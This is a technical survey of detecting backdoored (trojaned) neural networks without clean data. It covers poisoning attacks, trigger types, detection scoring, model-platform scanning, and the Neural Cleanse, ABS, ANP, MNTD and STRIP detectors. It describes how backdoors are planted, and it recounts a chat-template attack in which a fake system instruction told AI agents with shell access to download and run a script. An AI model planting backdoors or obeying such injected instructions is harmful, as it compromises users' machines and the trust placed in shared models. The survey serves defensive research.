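# Detecting Trojaned Models Without Clean Validation Data

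## Trojaned models: triggers, targets and how detection is scored

A trojaned model is a neural network that behaves normally until its input contains a particular pattern or feature, called the trigger, and then produces an output that an attacker chose in advance. This hidden behaviour is called a trojan or, in much of the literature, a backdoor. It is stored in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and nobody can find it by reading them, as one might find a malicious line in source code. Researchers have therefore built detectors, programs that examine a trained model and estimate whether it contains a trojan. Most detectors need clean validation data, which are correctly labelled inputs without triggers, of the kind the model was built to handle. People who check other people's models often have no such data, and since about 2020 a line of research has tried to detect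 trojans without it. Most of this work concerns image classifiers, networks that sort pictures into a fixed list of classes, though attackers can trojan language models too.

### The stop sign

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) described the threat model the field still uses. Training a large network can take weeks on many processors, so people pay someone else to do it, or download a trained network and adapt it. When they pay a trainer, they specify the network's architecture, send the training data and receive the weights. They accept the network only if it reaches a required accuracy on a validation set that the trainer never sees. A dishonest trainer must therefore produce a network that passes this test but misbehaves on inputs with some secret property.

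Gu and colleagues trojaned a network that recognises US traffic signs. They took training pictures of stop signs, added a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note, and relabelled these pictures as speed-limit signs. The resulting network averaged 89.3% accuracy on clean signs, against 90.0% for one trained without the altered pictures, and it classified 90.3% of the stop signs with the square as speed-limit signs. They then stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

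In symbols, let f be the classifier, x a clean input with correct label y, and B the function that adds the trigger. The attacker picks a target class t, here "speed limit". A trojaned classifier then satisfies

f(x) = y and f(B(x)) = t,

which is, apart from notation, the definition in Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*. Real networks satisfy both equations most of the time rather than always. The share of triggered inputs that end up in the target class is the attack success rate, and attackers usually want it above 90%.

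The line between trojans and other model failures is not sharp. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, describe two failures that resemble trojans. A network that keeps misreading one class may be badly trained. A network without a trojan can also fail on adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone optimises after training to make it fail, so a sticker that changes the network's answer could be an adversarial example or a trigger. TrojAI, a research programme that the US intelligence agency IARPA started in 2020, trained its test models to be accurate and resistant to adversarial examples, partly to separate these cases from trojans. Its detectors still raised false alarms, often over ordinary errors in the models. A trojan differs from these other failures because someone put it there, but a detector has only the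 finished model to examine.

### How a trojan gets into the weights

Attackers most often trojan a model by poisoning its training data, as with the stop signs, and they can do it with very few examples. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, added about 50 pictures to a face-recognition training set of roughly 600,000 and got an attack success rate above 90%, without knowing the network's architecture or seeing the rest of the data. They also showed that the trigger could be a physical object, such as a particular pair of reading glasses.

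An attacker who runs the training has more freedom, and can change the learning rate or the quantity that training minimises. It is also possible to skip training and edit the weights of a finished network. Yu and colleagues cite an attack of this sort that plants a trojan in a 200-class model in 73.3 milliseconds, and others that flip individual bits in the memory of a running system. (Malicious code hidden in a model file is a separate problem, with its own scanners.)

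Adapting a downloaded model to a new task does not reliably remove a trojan. Gu and colleagues took a trojaned US sign network and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish signs, as an unsuspecting user might. The new network scored 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% when the trigger was present. A network that started from an untrojaned US model lost only about two and a half points when the trigger was present.

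### Kinds of trigger

The function B can be almost anything, which is a large part of why detection is hard. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, point out that a detector designed around one way of embedding a trigger may fail when the attacker used another. Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *FREEEAGLE*, tested five kinds:

- A patch replaces a small block of pixels, like the yellow square. If m is a mask equal to 1 inside the block and 0 outside, and p is the patch, then B(x) = (1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p, where ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel.
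- A blended trigger mixes a second picture faintly into the whole input: B(x) = (1 − α)x + αp. Fu and colleagues set α to 0.2, so a fifth of every pixel's value comes from the attacker's picture. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, credits the idea to Chen and colleagues.
- A filter changes the look of the entire image, for example by giving it the colours of an old photograph.
- A natural feature requires no editing at all. The network labels ordinary photographs of sheep correctly, but labels a sheep in a green meadow "wolf".
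- A mixture combines features of two ordinary classes. An image that is half car and half frog goes to the target class, while cars and frogs on their own do not.

Patches and blended pictures are pixel-space triggers, since the attacker performs the same operation on every image. The other three are feature-space triggers, whose effect on the pixels depends on what the image shows. This distinction matters because many detectors search for a small, compact change that alters the classifier's prediction. A filter changes every pixel, so there is no compact change to find. Mixtures are also hard to detect because they combine features that any clean network has to learn. In *Composite Backdoor Attack for Deep Neural Network by Mixing Existing Benign Features*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2020) planted such trojans in networks for seven tasks, and the two leading detectors they tried found none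 of them.

### Which classes the trigger affects

A class-agnostic trojan makes the network classify every input with the trigger as the target class. A class-specific trojan does this only for inputs from chosen source classes, and the network still classifies triggered inputs from other classes correctly. If S is the set of source classes, then f(B(x)) = t when y is in S, and f(B(x)) = y otherwise.

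Relabelling pictures from the source classes is not enough to produce a class-specific trojan, because the network may learn the simpler rule that any picture with the trigger belongs to class t. In *Demon in the Variant* (2019), Di Tang and colleagues added cover samples, which are pictures from other classes that carry the trigger but keep their correct labels. These teach the network to ignore the trigger outside S. An attacker might want a class-specific trojan, according to Fu and colleagues, to be the only person who can get past a face-recognition lock, even if others discover the trigger. An attacker who wants to sell a way past the lock needs a class-agnostic trojan instead, so that any customer can use it.

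Some trojans have more than one target. In the all-to-all attack that Gu and colleagues tried on handwritten digits, the trigger makes the model classify each digit i as i + 1.

Testing for accuracy reveals none of these, because the test images do not contain the trigger. The 200 clean classifiers that Fu and colleagues trained to recognize 43 types of German traffic sign averaged 90.23% accuracy on clean test images. Their classifiers with a class-agnostic patch trojan averaged 88.96%, and those with a class-specific patch trojan averaged 90.44%. Both attacks succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. The widest average gap on any of their four datasets was three percentage points, and even that would be of little use to someone who receives a single model and has no clean version to compare it with. Natural features are a partial exception, because a test set might well include sheep in meadows.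 But the tester would then see a network that sometimes confuses sheep with wolves, which is not an obvious sign of a trojan.

### Features, logits and posteriors

Many detectors look inside the network, so it helps to divide the network into two parts. The earlier layers form the feature extractor, F, which turns an image into a list of internal features. The later layers form the classifier part, C, which turns those features into one raw score per class, called a logit. The dividing point varies between papers. Yu and colleagues count only the final layer as the classifier part, while Fu and colleagues cut VGG-16, a standard image network, at its eighth layer.

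In the final layer the arithmetic is short. If h is the list of features that reaches it, the logit for class i is

z_i = w_i · h + b_i,

where w_i is a list of weights belonging to that class and b_i a constant called the bias. The softmax function then converts the logits into posteriors, probabilities that add up to 1:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j).

If a picture of a stop sign produces logits of 4 for "stop", 2 for "speed limit" and 1 for "warning", the posteriors are about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. If a trigger then raises the "speed limit" logit to 7 and leaves the others unchanged, the posterior for "speed limit" rises to 0.95 and that for "stop" falls to 0.05, although the evidence for a stop sign is as strong as before. Fu and colleagues explain trojans in roughly this way, saying that the feature extractor picks up the trigger along with everything else in the picture and the classifier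 part gives the trigger's features priority.

Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit leaves all the posteriors unchanged, so a detector that uses logits can pick up differences in that level that a detector using only posteriors cannot.

### Flagging, naming and removing

Given a suspect model, a defender may want to know whether it contains a trojan, which class is the target, or how to remove the trojan. Detectors usually address the first two questions together. A detector that scores each class separately can flag the model when one class's score stands out and name that class as the target, which tells the user which wrong answer to worry about. However, a detector may flag a trojaned model but name the wrong class, and an all-to-all trojan has no single target class.

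Detection without clean data is limited to flagging models and naming targets. Removing the trojan, or mitigation, is a separate task that tends to require clean data. Wang and colleagues, for example, pair a detector that uses no clean samples with a removal method that uses a few. Reese and colleagues warn that removal always sacrifices some accuracy on clean inputs, even if the model had no trojan, and that it may leave part of a trojan behind.

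### Scores and thresholds

A typical detector reduces each model to one number, an anomaly score, and flags the model if the score exceeds a threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of trojaned models that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean models that it wrongly flags. Take four trojaned models with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3, and five clean ones with scores of 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1. The threshold decides how good the detector looks:

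| Threshold | Trojaned models flagged | Clean models flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 5 | 50% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 5 | 75% | 20% |
| 0.25 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 100% | 40% |

A detector's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) do not depend on how common trojans are, but the probability that a flagged model is trojaned does. About half of the 19,264 models that TrojAI generated contained trojans. If only 10 models in 1,000 did, a detector with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5% would flag 9 trojaned models and about 50 clean ones.

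To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers plot TPR against FPR at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, the AUROC. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen trojaned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, with ties counted as half. In the example, the trojaned model scores higher in 17 of the 20 pairs, so the AUROC is 0.85. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. TrojAI adopted AUROC as its main measure after trying cross-entropy, which penalises a detector heavily for confident wrong answers. Under cross-entropy, teams had been spending their time adjusting the probabilities their detectors reported, even where the yes-or-no answers were already mostly right.

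Even a high AUROC doesn't determine the threshold a detector needs to classify models as clean or trojaned. Fu and colleagues chose theirs with a calibration set, a group of models whose status is known. They set aside 30% of their clean and trojaned models for this set, took the lowest threshold that kept the FPR on those models at or below 5%, and measured both rates on the remaining 70%. A detector can therefore need no images for the model under inspection and still depend on other models, some deliberately trojaned, to set its threshold.

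## Why someone who scans uploaded models often has no clean data

Researchers usually design data-free detection for the maintainers of model platforms, which are sites where third parties share or sell trained models. These maintainers want to catch trojaned models before anyone uses them. The usual example is Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models with public weights. Another is AWS Marketplace, where companies sell access to their models.

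### What the maintainer has to work with

The models come from strangers, and Fu and colleagues assume the worst case, in which the uploader chose all the training data and set every weight. A familiar account name is only limited reassurance. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker could hijack a trusted account, or copy a harmless model, alter it and post it as an improved version. The study is concerned with malicious code, but the same methods would work for altered weights.

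In principle, a defender can look for a trojan in the training data, the finished model, or the inputs that reach the deployed model. A platform never sees the training data. Inputs arrive only once a customer is running the model, perhaps in a car, and Fu and colleagues point out that somebody has by then already taken the risk of deploying it. That leaves the finished model, for which the maintainer has the full architecture and weights. Researchers call this white-box access.

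Models are also uploaded too quickly for anyone to review them all by hand or write to each uploader for test images. Siddiq and colleagues put the number on Hugging Face at about 2.1 million in January 2026. By 26 November there were 3,273,389 public model repositories (a repository is the folder that holds a model's files and description), according to *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026). *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (Erfan, Ryan and Rahman, 2026) counted 100,576 repositories created in 2022 and 1,145,805 created in 2025, or about 3,100 a day in 2025. Any check has to run automatically and with little compute, and even a low false-positive rate would produce a very large number of false alarms.

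Few of these models are image classifiers, the kind most trojan detectors examine. Erfan and colleagues studied the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads and found that 82,591 generate text and only 1,082 classify images.

### The case that the data are missing

Fu and colleagues argue that third parties often upload models without validation data, and that for some private tasks the maintainer cannot easily gather a substitute. Their example is a classifier that diagnoses a rare disease from medical images. Few patients have the disease, their scans are confidential, and the maintainer would need a specialist to label any scans they found. The argument needs both points, because a maintainer who can collect suitable images independently has little need for the uploader's data.

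Wang and colleagues add two cases in which a classifier's user lacks its training data. The training set may be proprietary, so the user never had it, or the classifier may belong to a legacy system whose training set people have long forgotten.

These two cases are weaker examples than the rare disease. A legacy classifier that is still running receives new inputs every day, and its owner could label some of them. Someone who downloads a traffic-sign classifier presumably has a camera and some traffic signs. Wang and colleagues say that most detectors for finished models assume the defender can independently collect a small, clean set of samples from every class. They offer their own detector, which needs no clean samples, for situations where such samples are very rare or expensive, and do not suggest that this is always the case.

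However, people who download models often lack data. Fu and colleagues list the amount of data needed to train a network as one reason people download a trained one. A platform is worse off than any of its users, because it needs data for all of their tasks rather than just one.

### What sellers and uploaders hand over

Fu and colleagues name AWS Marketplace as a place where models often arrive without validation data, but AWS's *Requirements and best practices for creating machine learning products* requires sellers to post sample inputs on GitHub. A model that sorts inputs into several classes needs at least one file per class, so a classifier for 43 types of German traffic sign would need at least 43 pictures. The seller must also describe the source and size of the training data, report the model's performance on validation data, and supply a demonstration that buyers can run without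 finding their own data. The rules may have been looser when Fu and colleagues wrote in 2023. AWS also says its staff may contact sellers whose published products fall short, so a product can evidently appear on the site without meeting every requirement.

Before a model goes on sale, AWS runs it on test data that the seller provides. The run shows that the software package containing the model starts and responds. It does not measure accuracy, as AWS's *Creating your Amazon SageMaker resource* states, and AWS does not check the input data. AWS's *Create a Model Package Resource* tells sellers of private models to provide only data that they want to expose publicly, so the seller of a rare-disease classifier would have to find scans cleared for publication or use a stand-in.

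A maintainer at AWS has some sample inputs for most models on sale, but they are few and the seller picked them. A buyer has the same samples but cannot run a detector on the model's weights. AWS's *Security and intellectual property with Amazon SageMaker AI* explains that buyers can send inputs to a model and read its outputs but cannot obtain its files. Fu and colleagues treat AWS Marketplace as a setting where the defender has white-box access, but that could be true only for AWS itself.

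On Hugging Face the nearest equivalent is the model card, a description that accompanies the model and may name the dataset behind it. Erfan and colleagues ran a tool that extracts this information automatically, and it found a named dataset for 38,542 of the 97,940 models, or 39.35%. Their breakdown by task gives a different picture for image classifiers:

| Task | Models with over 100 downloads | Models that name a dataset | Share |
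|---|---|---|---|
| Text generation | 82,591 | 30,978 | 38% |
| Text classification | 1,266 | 720 | 57% |
| Image classification | 1,082 | 914 | 84% |

Most reasonably popular image classifiers are published with a dataset name, which counts against the premise of data-free detection, at least for the models that its detectors mostly examine. Erfan and colleagues left out every repository with 100 downloads or fewer, and the three million or so they excluded may be worse documented.

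Even when an uploader names the training dataset, the data may be private or deleted. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) checked whether training data were disclosed and available for a sample of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face. The share of downloads going to models that met both conditions fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. Before late 2022, about three quarters of downloads were of models that classify text or images or turn them into numerical features. Larger generative models now account for many of the downloads, so the fall does not necessarily mean that training data for image classifiers are disclosed less often.

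### When public data would do

A maintainer who cannot get the original data can look for surrogate data, meaning similar data gathered elsewhere. Hugging Face alone hosts more than 500,000 public datasets. Somebody has very probably published suitable pictures for a classifier of traffic signs, household objects or handwritten digits. If not, the maintainer could take some, for example by photographing traffic signs.

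Surrogate data need the same classes as the model and correct labels, and the images should resemble those the model was built for in subject, camera, cropping and lighting. No public dataset contains the classes of a model that sorts one manufacturer's faulty parts or recognises one company's employees. The shortage may be less obvious for a rare-disease classifier, because plenty of scans of the right organ could be available with almost none showing the disease.

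Images that differ from a model's training data can mislead a detector. A clean network may well favour one class when given unfamiliar images, and a trojan also tends to produce an unexplained preference for one class. How much this matters depends on how the detector uses its samples.

Matching a dataset to a model is manageable for one model but hard for millions. If a model's outputs are numbered rather than named, the maintainer must first work out what class 17 is. The maintainer also needs to know how a candidate dataset was collected and labelled. Hugging Face says its datasets come with extensive documentation in dataset cards, but *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) found documentation for only 1,925 datasets on the site, or 28.48%. That figure is old, and the site has grown enormously since. Many public datasets also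 come from strangers, as the models do.

The premise is therefore strongest for the user Fu and colleagues had in mind, a platform that must check everything automatically, and for tasks where the data are confidential. It is much weaker for someone checking one well-known image classifier, who can often find clean pictures in an afternoon and could then use the ordinary detectors as well.

### Why the uploader's own samples are poor evidence

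Requiring clean samples with every upload, as AWS nearly does, would not solve the problem, because an attacker would supply samples too. A validation set protects the buyer only if the trainer never sees it, and samples from the uploader don't meet that condition.

If the trigger is a yellow square and the target class is "speed limit", the attacker could send pictures of speed-limit signs with yellow squares on them, labelled "speed limit". The model classifies these pictures correctly, so comparing its predictions with the labels doesn't reveal the trojan. But a detector that takes them as examples of normal inputs will treat the yellow square as a normal part of the class, and may then fail to recognise it as a trigger. A person looking through the samples might wonder about the squares, but would be much less likely to notice a second picture blended faintly into each image, or to find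 anything odd about sheep in a meadow. If the trojan is class-specific, the attacker can also add the trigger to samples from outside the source classes without causing any errors.

An attacker could also send clean images and train the model to pass a scan that uses them. A detector that starts from the same images each time would be easier to fool than one whose images the attacker cannot predict.

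Honest uploaders are less of a problem, even those who unknowingly trained on poisoned data. Chen and colleagues poisoned only about one training picture in 12,000. If the victim of such an attack gave the platform 1,000 random pictures from that training set, there would be about an 8% chance that any carried the trigger. However, the platform cannot tell this uploader from an attacker, so it has to treat their samples alike.

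The maintainer can avoid most of these difficulties by obtaining data independently. A public dataset named on the model card is suitable if the maintainer downloads it from its original publisher and that publisher is not the uploader under another name. Even if the uploader lied about which dataset the model was trained on, a classifier that can do the advertised task should still do well on the named dataset.

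### Scanning files is a different job

Model platforms already scan uploaded files for malicious software, but these scans don't look for trojans in the models themselves. Hugging Face runs every file through the open-source antivirus program ClamAV whenever someone changes a repository, according to its *Malware Scanning*. It also checks files in the pickle format, long the default for models built with the PyTorch library. A pickle file is in effect a list of instructions, and can run code on the user's computer as soon as the user opens it. The scanner lists the outside functions that the file calls and highlights suspicious ones, a method that *Pickle Scanning* describes as "not 100% foolproof". A third scan looks for passwords and access keys that uploaders have left in their files by mistake, according to *2024 Security Feature Highlights*.

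Outside firms supply more scanners. According to Hugging Face's *Third-party scanner*, JFrog's scanner parses any code it finds in a model file and checks whether the code is malicious. A second Hugging Face page with the same title describes Protect AI's scanner, Guardian, which catches attacks through pickle files and through Keras, another model library. Cisco has announced that it will scan every public file on Hugging Face with an updated version of ClamAV. AWS scans sellers' software packages for vulnerabilities. None of this documentation describes a test for behaviour that a model has learned.

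A file scanner could hardly find such behaviour, because a trojaned network and a clean one with the same architecture can have files of identical size and layout that differ only in the values of the weights. The scanner has no code to parse and no known signature to match. Hugging Face recommends a safer format, safetensors, which stores weights without executable code. This protects the user's computer, but the stored weights can still contain a trojan.

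In the largest recent scan, Düzgün, writing for the security project Malspark, checked all 3,273,389 of Hugging Face's public model repositories on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones, from two attackers. The five had 2,428 downloads in total by the next day, though the number of victims may be lower because Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people. All five were language models in GGUF, a format popular with people who run models on their own computers.

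A GGUF file begins with a header and a table of where each tensor, or block of weights, is stored. Programs that load the file read those blocks and ignore anything after the last one. An attacker known as Mir2k used this space to hide a program that gives an outsider control of a Windows computer. (Security researchers call this a remote access trojan, an unrelated use of the word.) The hidden program did nothing until Mir2k altered the file's chat template, a short script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads. The new template contained an instruction to begin every answer with a command, and a user who copied and ran that command would unpack and start the hidden program.

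The other attacker, timdedid, used only the template. When a user's message contained a certain phrase, the template inserted a fake system instruction that ordered any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. The attack doesn't involve the weights, although it looks very much like a trojan from the outside. The trigger is written in the template, where anyone who opens the file can read it.

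Düzgün also released a tool that finds these payloads without running the model and rebuilds a clean file with the weights unchanged. This fully repairs the five models, but it would leave a learned trojan intact. The scan is therefore good evidence that hidden programs and poisoned templates of these kinds are rare on Hugging Face, but it provides no evidence about learned trojans in the other 3,273,384 repositories.

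Düzgün cites an older technique from 2021, in which researchers hid malware in the least significant digits of a network's weights. This is closer to a trojaned model, but the weights only stored the malware. The network had not learned to do anything new, and another program had to extract the malware before it could run.

### Learned trojans in the wild

There is little public evidence that anyone has planted a learned trojan on a model platform. The most specific report is from 2023, when a researcher developing a detector for text models announced on a web forum that it had flagged two classifiers on Hugging Face, one that judged whether comments were toxic and one that rated film reviews.

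The researcher had the language model GPT-2 continue short pieces of text and used each piece with its continuation as a test input. Many of these texts had a peculiar style, repeating a phrase several times or reusing a sentence structure. Almost any toxic comment in this style got past the toxicity classifier, whereas most other classifiers still labelled such texts correctly. The researcher took this as a sign that somebody had deliberately trained the weakness into the two models.

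It is reasonable to suspect a trojan, but the evidence supports little more than suspicion. The researcher conceded that the texts could count as adversarial examples, but argued that their failure to work on other models pointed to a trojan. However, adversarial examples often fail to transfer between models, and a badly trained classifier can have weaknesses that better ones lack. A classifier may also never have seen strings of repeated phrases in training. The tests show that two classifiers were fragile in an unusual way, but not that an attacker caused it.

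The lack of better cases is hard to interpret. Attackers may prefer ordinary malware, because a hidden program can give them control of a computer immediately, while a trojaned classifier is useful only if somebody deploys it where the attacker can present the trigger. Learned trojans may also be circulating unnoticed, because a successful one has no visible effect in normal use and platforms do not appear to test for them routinely, although Microsoft has built a scanner for trojans in language models. Even when a detector flags a model, as in 2023, confirming the suspicion may require the training data or a record of the training process, which often only the uploader has.

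## What clean samples do in trojan detection, and what must replace them

Most of the well-known trojan defences rely on clean samples, but each uses them differently, and replacing the samples with random noise would harm some defences far more than others. Neural Cleanse, ABS and STRIP, from 2019, and ANP and MNTD, from 2021, became the standard points of comparison. These five show clearly what clean data contribute, and therefore what a detector without clean data must get elsewhere, although anyone choosing a detector today would look at newer ones.

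### Neural Cleanse

If a yellow square makes a network classify any traffic sign as "speed limit", a change to a few pixels is enough to move every sign into that class. Moving every sign into "no entry" should take a much larger change. Wang, Yao and colleagues, in *Neural Cleanse* (2019), built a detector on this difference. For each class t in turn, it searches for a mask m and a pattern p that make the network classify clean images as t. The mask's entries can lie anywhere between 0 and 1, so the search can adjust them gradually by gradient descent. It minimises

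(average over x in X of ℓ_t((1 − m) ⊙ x + m ⊙ p)) + λ‖m‖₁.

Here X is a set of clean images, and ℓ_t is minus the logarithm of the posterior for class t, which is small when the network gives t a high probability. The term ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask's entries, so it is roughly the number of pixels the trigger covers. A larger weight λ pushes the search toward smaller masks, and the program keeps adjusting λ so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the clean images.

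The detector now compares the mask sizes, one per class, to find any that are unusually small. It takes the median size, measures each class's distance from it, and takes the median of those distances, known as the median absolute deviation. Multiplying this by 1.4826 puts it on the same scale as a standard deviation, if the sizes follow a bell curve. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation, and Neural Cleanse flags any class with a small mask and an index above 2. Suppose seven classes have masks of 15, 60, 62, 65, 68, 70 and 74 pixels. The median is 65 and the median absolute deviation is 5, so the class with the 15-pixel mask has an index of 50 / (1.4826 × 5), or about 6.7. No other class has an index above 1.3.

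In the original tests, all six trojaned networks had an index above 3, and their clean counterparts stayed below 2. One of the six was a traffic-sign network whose trigger was a white square of 16 pixels. The search recovered a trigger in the same place, with a mask size of 14.7.

Neural Cleanse needs clean images because the quantity its search minimises is computed from them, and it needs a lot of them. Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *ABS*, ran it on networks for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, with triggers that covered 6% of the image. It detected about 67% of the trojans with all 50,000 training images, but only 20% with one image per class, or ten in all. Each image constrains the search, and ten presumably leave room for many small patterns unrelated to the trojan.

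Random noise would distort the comparison between classes in two ways. Liu and colleagues explain that the mask for an ordinary class has to be large because it must overpower the normal features of every image. Noise has no such features, so the masks for ordinary classes could shrink towards the size of the real trigger. A network may also put nearly all noise images in one class, say "no entry". These images need no change to be classified that way, so the mask for "no entry" would shrink to almost nothing, and the outlier test would flag it even though no attacker had touched that class. Photographs from another domain contain edges and objects, which helps with the first problem, but a traffic-sign network could still put most pictures of animals in the same class.

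The nearest thing to an experiment is Fu and colleagues' comparison of Neural Cleanse with DF-TND, a data-free detector from 2020 that they describe as sharing Neural Cleanse's idea but starting from noise images. They tested both on networks with class-agnostic patch trojans, with false-positive rates of 5% or less, and gave Neural Cleanse the full training set. DF-TND flagged 76% of the trojaned ResNet-50 networks, 23% of the GoogLeNets and none of the VGG-16s, while Neural Cleanse flagged 75%, 100% and 90%. The two detectors differ in more than their starting images, so noise may not explain the whole gap. But a detector that starts from noise can evidently succeed on one architecture and fail completely on another.

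### ABS

Liu and colleagues designed ABS (Artificial Brain Stimulation) for collections of models that come with perhaps one test image per class. ABS runs the network on a clean image and records the activation, or output value, of every neuron in a layer. It then varies one neuron's activation while holding the others at their recorded values, and tracks the class scores. In the paper's illustration, a neuron has an activation of 20 on a clean image and 70 when the trigger is present. Manually setting it to 70 raises the score for "car" from 0.1 to 1.2 and changes the prediction.

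This alone does not reveal a trojan, because a neuron that responds to wheels could also raise the score for "car". ABS therefore repeats the test on images of the other classes and keeps the smallest rise, because a trojan's neuron should raise the score whatever the image shows. It also favours neurons that raise one class much more than any other. For each of the ten best candidates, it searches for a trigger that activates the neuron without changing the rest of the layer. It uses 30% of the images for this search and the others to measure how often the trigger works. ABS flags the model if the trigger works far more often than triggers built from randomly chosen neurons.

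The first part of this procedure might work without clean images. Liu and colleagues picture a class-agnostic trojan as a ridge across the entire activation space, so a scan starting anywhere should cross it. If they are right, activations recorded on noise would work as well as any others. The later steps need more varied images. Noise images are statistically similar, so a hundred of them may test a neuron little better than one would, and neurons that respond to wheels could wrongly pass the test. The final success rate would also be less informative, because a noise image contains no stop sign or cat for the trigger to override.

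Images from another domain would be better substitutes, since they at least differ from one another. But they might produce combinations of activations that never occur in the network's normal use, and a neuron that looks suspicious in such a combination may be harmless.

### ANP and MNTD

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) was designed to remove trojans, but Fu and colleagues turned it into a detector. They perturb the network's neurons to do as much harm as possible, then measure how much accuracy the network loses on its original task. The neurons of trojaned networks are more sensitive to this, so a large drop suggests a trojan. In their comparison, they let ANP use the full training and test sets.

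ANP cannot work on noise, because noise has no correct labels. If the defender labels noise images at random from 43 classes, any network will be about 2.3% accurate, whether or not its neurons have been perturbed. The defender could instead treat the network's original predictions as correct and count how many change, but this measures how stable the network is on noise, which may have little to do with how well it classifies traffic signs. Photographs of animals have the same problem, since none of the 43 labels fits them.

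In MNTD, the defender uses clean, labelled data to train a group of clean and trojaned networks, then trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. The classifier can inspect a suspect model in almost no time, but preparing it is slow. Wang, Xiang and colleagues, who designed the data-free detector MM-BD, needed 32 hours to prepare a detector of this type for CIFAR-10, and left it out of their tests on other datasets because preparation took so long. They also point out that such a detector may miss types of trigger that its training networks did not include.

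Noise would be a poor basis for these reference networks. A network trained on random pictures with random labels can only memorise them, so the second classifier would learn what trojans look like in networks very unlike the suspect. Training on another domain is more promising. A trojaned traffic-sign network and a trojaned face-recognition network could well have something in common, particularly if they share an architecture. A defender who relies on this assumes that the signs of a trojan carry over from one task to another, and some data-free detectors depend on much the same assumption.

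### STRIP

STRIP examines the inputs to a deployed model. It blends different clean images into each incoming picture and checks whether the prediction changes. Blending often changes the label of an ordinary stop sign, but a picture with a class-agnostic trigger tends to stay in the target class, so STRIP flags inputs whose predictions are unusually stable. Fu and colleagues gave it 128 clean images and one triggered image for each model.

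Of the five defences, STRIP has the least trouble using noise, at least for its overlays, which only have to disrupt the picture underneath. Wang, Xiang and colleagues note that some defences of this kind already use random noise. The defender still needs ordinary inputs to learn how often a normal prediction survives the overlays, but a deployed model receives plenty of those. However, STRIP can detect an attack only when an attacker presents the trigger, which a platform scanning uploaded models never sees. If the platform did have a triggered picture, it would have little need for a detector, because it could run the picture through the model and check the output.

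### The jobs that clean data perform

Clean images do four things in these defences, and some are much easier to replace than others. First, they keep the search in a realistic region of the input space. A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels consists of 3,072 numbers, and nearly every combination of them looks like static. Training shapes a network's behaviour on natural pictures but does not determine much of its behaviour on other inputs, so a search through static can find strong responses that reflect neither the training nor a trojan. Labelled images can also restrict the search to a chosen class, which matters when a trigger affects only that class. One replacement is to generate pictures by working backwards from the model. Wang, Xiang and colleagues cite detectors that run a Neural Cleanse-style search on such pictures.

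Clean images also show which activations are normal. Without that baseline, a detector can't tell that an activation of 70 is suspicious where 20 is usual. In *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) present HTell, a detector that instead passes 32 noise images through the network's early layers and records the range of the outputs. This range shows whether the values can be negative and roughly how large they get, which is less detailed than knowing how a particular neuron responds to a stop sign.

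The third use of clean data, measuring accuracy, has no real substitute. Without data, a detector cannot check whether a model does its advertised job or confirm that a suspected trigger changes predictions on real inputs. It has to infer a trojan from some other irregularity in the model, which can give good grounds for suspicion but not proof.

Finally, clean data help a defender set a detection threshold. The defender can see how the detector behaves on ordinary inputs, or train clean models and see how they score. Without clean data, the defender can compare the suspect model's classes with one another, as Neural Cleanse does after computing its masks, or use a threshold taken from models built for other tasks.

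### A specification for a data-free detector

A platform has only white-box access to the model. It has no clean, surrogate or triggered inputs, and it doesn't know whether the model contains a trojan or what the trigger looks like. The detector must therefore make its own probes, which could be whole images or lists of internal features that it feeds directly to the model's later layers.

A data-free detector also cannot assume a particular type of trigger. The objective in Neural Cleanse contains the formula for a patch, and methods of this kind miss triggers such as a change of style, according to *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers*, by Wang, Mei and colleagues. Even a plain patch can go undetected if it is large. When Wang, Yao and colleagues enlarged the white square on their traffic signs beyond 14 by 14 pixels, in images 32 pixels wide, the target class's mask no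 longer stood out from those of the other classes. Liu and colleagues observe that attackers have little reason to keep a trigger small, because nobody sees it until the attack. A data-free detector would do better to look for the effect on the target class, which all triggers have in common.

Class-specific trojans make the search much bigger. A mask that must work on every clean image will not settle on a trigger that affects only stop signs. In Fu and colleagues' tests on traffic-sign networks, Neural Cleanse flagged every class-agnostic patch trojan but only 21% of the class-specific ones, although it had the full training set. Wang, Yao and colleagues proposed to search separately for each pair of source and target class, using images from the source class. With n classes there are n(n − 1) such pairs:

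| Classes | Searches, one per target class | Searches, one per source-target pair |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 90 |
| 43 | 43 | 1,806 |
| 200 | 200 | 39,800 |
| 1,283 | 1,283 | 1,644,806 |

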